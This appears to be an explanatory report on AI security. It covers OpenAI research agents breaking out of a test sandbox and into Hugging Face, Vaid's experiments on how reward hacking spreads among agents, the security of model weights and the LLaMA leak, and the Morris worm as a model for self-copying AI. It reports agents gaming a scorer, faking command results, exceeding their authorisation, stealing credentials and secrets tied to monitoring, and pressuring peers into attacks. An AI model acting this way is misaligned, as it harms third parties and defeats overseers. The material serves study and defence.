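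OpenAI had treated the episode as an ordinary security hole for staff to find and close. According to the company, the leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. One team had seen the board in May and other employees had recognised it on 27 June, but this information had not reached the people who decided to restart the tests.

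Rebuilding the server erased the agents' messages but did not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. After the repair, the model went back to the same kind of task, with a server that still linked the sandboxes to one another and to the internet.

### From the server to Hugging Face

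The agents got out again within hours by finding another way to make the server connect to the internet for them. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first visit to an outside website to 00:06 on 8 July. Later that day the agents set up a new message board, this time writing messages as folder names. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

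The agents originally set out to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had not included.

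This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find details of the scorer or records of earlier runs. On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July, an agent exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to read a server's internal files. That afternoon, agents exploited a related weakness to run their own commands. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

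At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. They proposed a change to one of these, but nobody merged it into the company's software.

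Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. They also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said that the company's published software was clean.

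These findings cover only what the company could examine. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents may have had the access to make an unauthorised software release, even though they did not make one. The agents' narrow focus on the test probably limited the damage more than any barrier did. An attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's customers could have done much more damage with the same credentials.

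The agents also affected other organisations, but to a lesser extent. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research machines and read 956 stored secrets, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and these credentials might help an agent interfere with the monitoring.

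### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the activity, and the company stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder). Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was a group of AI agents, but could not tell which model they ran on. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their misuse filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. The agents that carried out the attack had been running without such filters.

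On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the software server. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

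By then, 13 days had passed since the agents got back online after the repair, and eight since Hugging Face had shut them out. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own network triggered the company's alert on 19 July. If they had not attacked that network after breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect them to the break-in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved this system using lessons from the incident, so the claim does not show how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

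### What many instances added

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to read internal files, but another was the first to run commands on the company's servers. Discoveries also remained available to other agents after the runs that produced them had ended. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then organised the work of hundreds of others.

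A test that is safe with isolated agents may be unsafe once they can communicate, because they can combine their discoveries. Suppose an attack requires four discoveries and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An isolated agent has a one in 100 million chance of making all four. Even with 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 0.001%. If they share their discoveries, only one of the 1,200 needs to make each one, and the chance that they have all four between them is over 99.99%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent.

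Some experiments required a group of agents. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how the scorer works and then use what it learned. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that left behind small programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. Other agents risked disabling their own target to test an idea for the rest of the group. For these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little of their budget left, sometimes under considerable pressure.

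The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote one another's work, and one asked for objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. They did try to fix such problems. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them.

Agents also weakened one another's restraint. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused on ethical grounds to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

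On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents found a signing key and code that the attacking agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. The later agents ran on another unreleased model, which was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra and had no part in the attack. AISI's agents had similarly reused leftover accounts on GitHub.

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

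None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

Many of these tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved, so the estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some correct flags by other means, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected.

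Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, meaning how much text a model could produce while working on a task. OpenAI had allowed some agents to produce far more text than its public products allow. The trend shows that a short test can underestimate what the same model will do in a long one. It does not show that longer reasoning itself makes a model behave worse, because a longer run also gives an agent more time to exhaust the legitimate approaches and more chances to come across the board.

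Training had encouraged the agents to look for other routes. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program that it could only test from outside. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that agents that were supposed to be separate shared data more often. OpenAI thinks the data sharing grew out of exercises in which it had allowed agents to collaborate.

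Anthropic's models had also looked for workarounds when their tasks were broken, so faulty tests are a common trigger for this behavior. But operators cannot always avoid such tests, because a test of the hardest abilities will include tasks that nobody knows how to solve.

### Experiments on how cheating spreads

The records from Hugging Face show that agents joined an attack after reading one another's messages, but they don't show how many would have done something similar alone. Vaid (2026) tested this with a much milder offence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He registered his designs and predictions in advance, then varied what agents could see of one another's work in 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents.

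Each agent received a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass it and told them to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in most cases with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used for about 80% of the agents. The rows come from different experiments, so only rows in the same group are directly comparable.

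| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **First problem** | |
| Working alone | 7% |
| Shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| Shared record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| **New problem with an empty record** | |
| After seeing an accepted cheat on the first problem | 70% |
| After an empty record on the first problem | 32% |
| **Networks of 256 agents** | |
| At least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
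| No cheating neighbour | 2% |

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the statement.

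Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. Even a cheat marked as rejected shows other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

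In the network experiments, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds; when they posted warnings, it reached 12%. The difference between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments with shared records, because Vaid planted only one cheater per network and did not otherwise control which agents had a cheating neighbour. Agents may also have cheated together because the problem they shared made cheating easy. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the second problem.

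Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Vaid's results make it more plausible that the message board changed the agents' behaviour as well as giving them information, although special-casing a faulty test is very different from breaking into a company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are also relevant to OpenAI's repair of 6 July. When Vaid gave a new problem to a fresh agent that had only a previous agent's notes, most of the effect of having seen a cheat disappeared. But his agents ran on models with fixed weights, whereas OpenAI's research model had trained while the first message board was in use, which may be why erasing the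 board did so little.

### How the accounts compare

OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators agree on the main events but give different weight to the agents' motives. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement in July gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. AI tools classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labelling around 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are right, keeping the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

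The accounts also seem to conflict on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained at least one faked result, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly arranged for another to run. Both statements may be true, since a log can accurately record the text that came back to the agent even if that text is false. Such a log would still mislead anyone monitoring the agents, just as a falsified one would. The faked results the investigators found were all small tests.

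The outside review has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

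The review leaves a larger gap about the operators, because OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own safeguards and response. No outsider has therefore confirmed what staff knew on 27 June or why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The company's first statement, on 21 July, did not mention the earlier warnings. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face wanted details of the attack released for others to study. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, so more may come out through the courts or regulators.

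### Recalling the research model

None of these accounts reports that the agents copied or stole model weights. OpenAI could therefore try to withdraw the research model by finding every copy on its own systems. OpenAI says it had shut down all work with the model's family and locked the weights by 23 July. It also says it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July, so the first shutdown may have been incomplete.

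On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI had wrongly believed for six days that the whole family was locked. The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

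Locking the weights does not undo any influence the model may already have had on other models. A model's habits can carry over to another model trained on its text, and the outside investigators did not examine whether this had happened. The recall also did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained available to the public.

It took nine days from the discovery of the link to Hugging Face to find the last known checkpoint. The recall should have been easy, because OpenAI had never released the model and only a few of its employees had used it.

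## The LLaMA leak and the security of model weights

OpenAI could track down the checkpoints of its research model because every known copy was on its own systems. Meta could not do this with its language model LLaMA, whose weights became public in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers.

### From approved researchers to everyone

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta let researchers download the weights, while other companies with comparable models mostly let outsiders use them through a website or an API, which sends requests to a model on the developer's own servers. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would approve access case by case for people at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories, under a non-commercial licence. Once a researcher had the files,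 only the licence restricted sharing them.

On Friday 3 March, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the weights on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta to add the link to its page for the model's code. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it stood by its way of sharing models.

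Meta also sent takedown requests to websites. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl, which it said hosted the model or helped people download it. Other users had already copied the project, so GitHub applied the request to 403 projects.

Meta's takedown requests made LLaMA harder to find but could not remove it from circulation. A copyright notice works on a company that hosts files, but BitTorrent has no central host. Meta also could not know who had already saved the weights, and any of those people could upload them again. Even on GitHub, users could challenge a removal if they thought the notice was mistaken. It was also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them.

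The leaked files were useful to ordinary people because LLaMA was small. Willison (2023), in *24th February 2023*, quotes the claim in Meta's research paper that the model can run on a single graphics chip. The largest models of 2026 need far more hardware, which would stop most hobbyists from running a stolen copy, but not a government or a large company.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that the leak had been predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead. The release formula supports their criticism, since a leak is over 99% likely if 500 people receive a file and each has a 1% chance of passing it on. The senators expected spammers and criminals to adopt LLaMA, but the harm they could point to was modest. Their examples of actual use were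 automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong answers.

### What a developer loses with the weights

A developer can't shut down leaked copies of its model, whereas OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The developer also can't monitor the leaked copies, because they run on other people's computers and it never sees the transcripts.

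Copied weights also come without the misuse filters, which are separate programs. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's publicly sold Claude Fable 5 and its restricted Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights but different filters. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

A leaked model keeps its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency with further training. LLaMA had little of it to begin with. The senators noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. If the developer later discovers flaws in the model, it also cannot correct them in the leaked copies.

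A leak does harm less directly than an agent's break-in, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and a thief may want them only for research or profit. But a break-in usually ends, whereas a leaked model stays available to anyone who later finds a harmful use for it.

### Where the copies are and who can reach them

RAND lists five settings in which developers have to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, the public API, and installation on another organisation's machines. Backups and old checkpoints add more copies. The table shows what a typical developer might have to protect.

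| Place | What is there | Who may be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Current weights and checkpoints | Researchers, engineers, administrators |
| Research machines | Finished models and experimental versions | Researchers and their AI agents |
| Servers that answer requests | A copy in the memory of each group of chips | Engineers running the service, data centre staff |
| Backups | Older versions | Storage administrators |
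| Cloud companies and customers with their own installation | Complete copies | Staff of those companies |
| Outside evaluators | Usually no weights, only API access | Testers, who can use the model but not copy its file |

Servers can account for most of the copies of a model's weights. If a model occupies 16 chips and the developer serves it on 16,000, there are 1,000 copies in memory at any moment, not counting stored files. Leading developers do not appear to publish their totals.

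Outside evaluators increase the number of people operating a model but not the number of copies of its weights. Anthropic's rules for testers, issued after the July incidents, allow a sandbox only one outside connection, to the model's API. A tester with such a connection can misuse the model or lose control of an agent, but can't give the weights away.

RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and considers this necessary for many other security measures. It also warns that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. The experts it interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. As a compromise, RAND proposes software that lets people work with a model without being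 able to read out the whole weights file.

### Later leaks and unauthorised access

In its 2024 report, RAND counts LLaMA as the one clear leak of a leading model up to that point, and a leak from the French company Mistral as arguably a second. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. As with LLaMA, the weights leaked through someone the developer had chosen to give them to.

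No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of a closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states.

However, outsiders have used a restricted model without permission. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to a group of more than 40 technology firms and other institutions, according to Tech Brew (2026). Members of a private chat group gained access the same day. One of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and The Next Web reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. They used the model regularly for two weeks until Bloomberg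 published the story, but not for hacking, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what may be the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and an outsider tipped off the company in April. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody had taken the weights, so cutting off the connection ended the intruders' access.

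The same report shows how many people outside a company can have access to its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside firms, rated or tested Claude through Anthropic's feedback platforms. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological filters for all of them, along with the logs that would have revealed misuse. Anthropic later searched the roughly 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning case. But it concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these firms, and it now considers it more likely that other gaps of this kind remain undiscovered.

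### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked roughly 30 experts which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that each should probably stop, and suggested measures for each. The higher levels also require several independent layers of security.

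| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

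Unlike biosafety levels, which are based on how dangerous a pathogen is, RAND's security levels are based on the attacker and do not specify which models need which level. They also differ in scope from sandboxes for agents. A model that tried to steal its own weights would start inside the developer's network with some legitimate access, so it would most resemble an insider, and SL1 and SL2 are not designed to stop insiders.

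The experts largely agreed on the two lowest security levels but not on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Expert knowledge of these threats does not prevent simple mistakes. RAND's list includes incorrect configuration, and Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, yet the firm's test machines had an internet connection that nobody had intended.

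### Where leading developers stand in 2026

Developers are more willing to describe their security measures than to say which security level they meet. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, introduced in May 2025, aim to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not states that target the company specifically, which is roughly the aim of SL3. In April 2026, after developing Mythos, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic reported in August that by early summer most teams had met the targets for returning to their normal work.

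Outside estimates are no higher. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. The speaker stresses that none of this is public, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

The evidence that nobody has reached SL5 is better. In March 2026 a non-profit task force published a first draft of requirements for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), and thanked senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so on these plans SL5 may not be ready before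 the models that most need it.

### Slowing down the file

Size is the one natural protection model weights have, because large files take longer to copy. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each important model in a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building, and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave. This limit would hold even if attackers controlled all the software inside.

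The time a thief needs to copy a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Copying a 2-terabyte file would take 27 minutes over an ordinary data centre link of 10 gigabits a second, but 23 days if the connection were capped at 1 megabyte a second. A thief who used only 1% of the permitted traffic under that cap, to avoid attention, would need more than six years.

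But the model's legitimate output must use the same connection. An instance that writes 50 words a second sends about 300 bytes a second, so the cap allows about 3,300 instances at a time. A public service with a thousand times as many instances would need a limit of about 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, a thief could take the whole file in 33 minutes, or in a little over two days using 1% of the traffic. Caps suit a research cluster much better than a popular product, which helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about them.

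Extra copies weaken the protection as well. An attacker who controlled ten enclaves, each with the 1-megabyte cap, could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in just over two days. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut the original 23 days to about six.

A cap therefore only delays theft, which helps only if somebody notices the theft and stops it. Developers can tighten the cap by sending out only a model's final answers and keeping its written reasoning inside. The cap would disrupt training most. Laboratories that spread a training run over several sites would have to move large amounts of data between the sites on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. The drives would also bypass the cap, so people would have to guard them.

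Anthropic has taken the simpler step of blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Staff must justify each connection rather than anticipate every one that might be dangerous. This would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through a server their operators had deliberately allowed them to reach.

### Fewer people, two approvals and safer chips

Anthropic has also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, meaning access that needs no fresh approval. The reduction covers automated accounts as well as employees' own, which matters now that AI agents do much of the work. An agent that finds a privileged account's login gains all of that account's access.

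The release formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of giving fewer people access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal the weights, and that one person is enough to carry out the theft. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 63% if 1,000 people have access and 2% if 20 do.

Requiring two people to approve each operation lowers the risk further. Among 20 people, the chance that at least two are dishonest in the same year is about 0.02%, and they would still have to find each other. Among 1,000 people, it is 26%, so the rule works best in a small group. These figures assume that people turn dishonest independently, but a foreign intelligence service might recruit two colleagues. An honest second person who approves requests without reading them adds no protection.

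Thiergart and colleagues would require two approvals for operations on the weights and two people in any room that houses the machines. They doubt that a company can vet employees well enough to withstand a state attacker, because companies lack a government's powers to investigate people. They also class AI models that try to steal their own weights as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave measures aimed specifically at them to later versions of the draft.

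Special hardware could reduce the number of people developers have to trust. In confidential computing, weights stay encrypted until they are inside the chip that uses them, so an administrator who controls the rest of the server cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers do not promise that the hardware will withstand a physical attack. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Chips take years to design, so developers who want better ones by 2028 have to persuade manufacturers now.

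### The dispute over published weights

Securing a model's weights is pointless if its developer publishes them, as Meta soon began to do. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, it released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Supporters of publication argue that it lets many more people study a model and find its flaws. In their critical letter to Meta, the senators accepted this and added that closed models could leave the technology in the hands of a few corporations. Experts told VentureBeat at the time that the letter threatened open-source AI. Someone who runs a model on their own machines has to trust whoever trained it, and ekr (2026) argues on security grounds that trusted developers should publish weights so that users do not have to rely on models from untrusted ones. Published weights also helped Hugging Face to analyse the attack by OpenAI's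 agents.

Opponents answer that published models remain available to criminals permanently, while a developer can update a closed model or block a user. Nobody knows everything a new model can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote after the LLaMA leak that each additional public model means "rolling the dice" on someone finding a dangerous ability, as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells access to closed models, but that does not make the argument wrong.

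The strongest argument against publishing model weights is that a developer that waits can still publish later, but cannot take the weights back once they are public. This favours waiting when a model is clearly more capable than anything already public. Otherwise, secrecy mainly protects the developer's investment.

A leak can combine the disadvantages of open and closed release. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. After the leak, only researchers who respected the licence had to wait for approval.

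### One careful developer among many

Even perfect security at one company may achieve little if others release similar models. Sotala argued more generally that when a cautious group contains its AI system, the benefit is limited if another group later builds one and sets it free.

Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of its weights leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 40%. If one developer reduces its own risk to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak falls only to 37%, so the public is hardly safer. If one of the other nine publishes its weights on purpose, a dangerous model becomes public whatever the first developer does.

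The calculation overstates the case, because models are not equally dangerous. The developer with the most capable model has the most to lose. If it keeps the weights safe, nobody else will have one as capable until a competitor catches up, and others can use that time to fix flaws the model could exploit. Poor security at the leading company would also help less careful developers, since a stolen model would save them the cost of training their own.

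Still, companies have an incentive to be careless, because security costs them money and slows their research, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), who propose a secure container in *Guillotine*, accept that it would work only if the law required developers to run dangerous models on it. In August 2026, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Outsiders would need a way to check compliance, since almost everything known about weight security in 2026 comes from the developers. A later RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries concludes that such a regime needs clear requirements, verification, enforcement and a capable institution to run it.

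## The Morris worm and tests of self-copying AI agents

LLaMA spread because people chose to download it and pass it on. A computer worm runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines, where the copies do the same. Researchers now test whether AI agents can spread model weights in the same way, an ability they call self-replication. The worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988 shows how a small miscalculation can defeat an author's plans once a program copies itself.

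### Morris's miscalculation

Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal. He released the worm from a machine at MIT to disguise where it came from. It entered other computers through weak passwords and flaws in common programs. It destroyed no files, and Morris meant it to use so little computing time that no one would notice it.

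Many copies on one machine would have slowed it down and revealed the worm, so Morris made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy. Because programmers could have protected a clean computer by making it falsely answer yes, he had the worm install itself anyway after every seventh yes. He relied on computers being shut down every week or two, which would clear the extra copies.

Morris badly underestimated how often copies would visit the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts in a single night. On an infected machine, that many visits would add about 32 copies under the one-in-seven rule.

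Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped to stop the worm, describes the rule differently in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). He says one copy in seven never checked for others. The check was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that copies arriving within seconds of one another could fail to detect each other, and that a copy due to stop kept attacking for some time before it did. The check failed more often on busy machines, so overloaded machines became more overloaded. A machine with several copies probably also attacked others faster.

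### How far the worm spread and how it ended

The worm began to spread at about 5 p.m. on 2 November. Staff at Stanford noticed it four hours later, and by early morning it had reached thousands of computers. Growing from one computer to 2,000 in 12 hours takes about 11 doublings, or one every 65 minutes.

The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, has a weak basis. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although the share of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

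University programmers stopped the worm by analysing its code and sharing repairs. A group at Berkeley published its first instructions within about 12 hours. The instructions included a repair to the mail program, but this closed only one of the worm's routes, and machines at Purdue that had the repair were infected again. The group also advised renaming standard programs that the worm needed, which worked against its other routes too. Programmers published more complete repairs that evening, and most sites were clear by the evening of 4 November. Before then, staff at one MIT centre had struggled because their machines kept reinfecting one another.

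Morris tried to help once he saw what was happening. A friend at Harvard posted an anonymous warning for him at 3:34 a.m., with three steps for stopping the worm, but it took more than a day to reach most readers because the network was overloaded and some sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out. Eichin and Rochlis call shutting down mail a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the repairs were sent by mail. Disconnecting a site completely did protect it, but also cut it off from news of the repairs.

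A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Experts told GAO that a slightly modified worm could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them. The mistake that made the worm disruptive also led people to find it quickly.

### When a population of copies grows

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. Morris's worm easily met this condition for one night, until operators fixed the flaws it exploited.

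A rogue AI, meaning one that runs outside anyone's control, would also need computing power. If it rents this, a simple model gives the factor by which the number of copies changes each month:

growth factor = (monthly income per copy ÷ monthly cost per copy) × share of copies that survive

Suppose, with hypothetical rates, that each copy earns 1.5 times its running cost each month and spends everything on computing for more copies. If cloud companies and police shut down 20% of the copies each month, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.2 each month (1.5 × 0.8), and one copy becomes about 80 in two years (1.2²⁴ ≈ 80). If they shut down 40%, the number falls by 10% each month (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). A population of 1,000 would then shrink to about 80 in two years and eventually die out.

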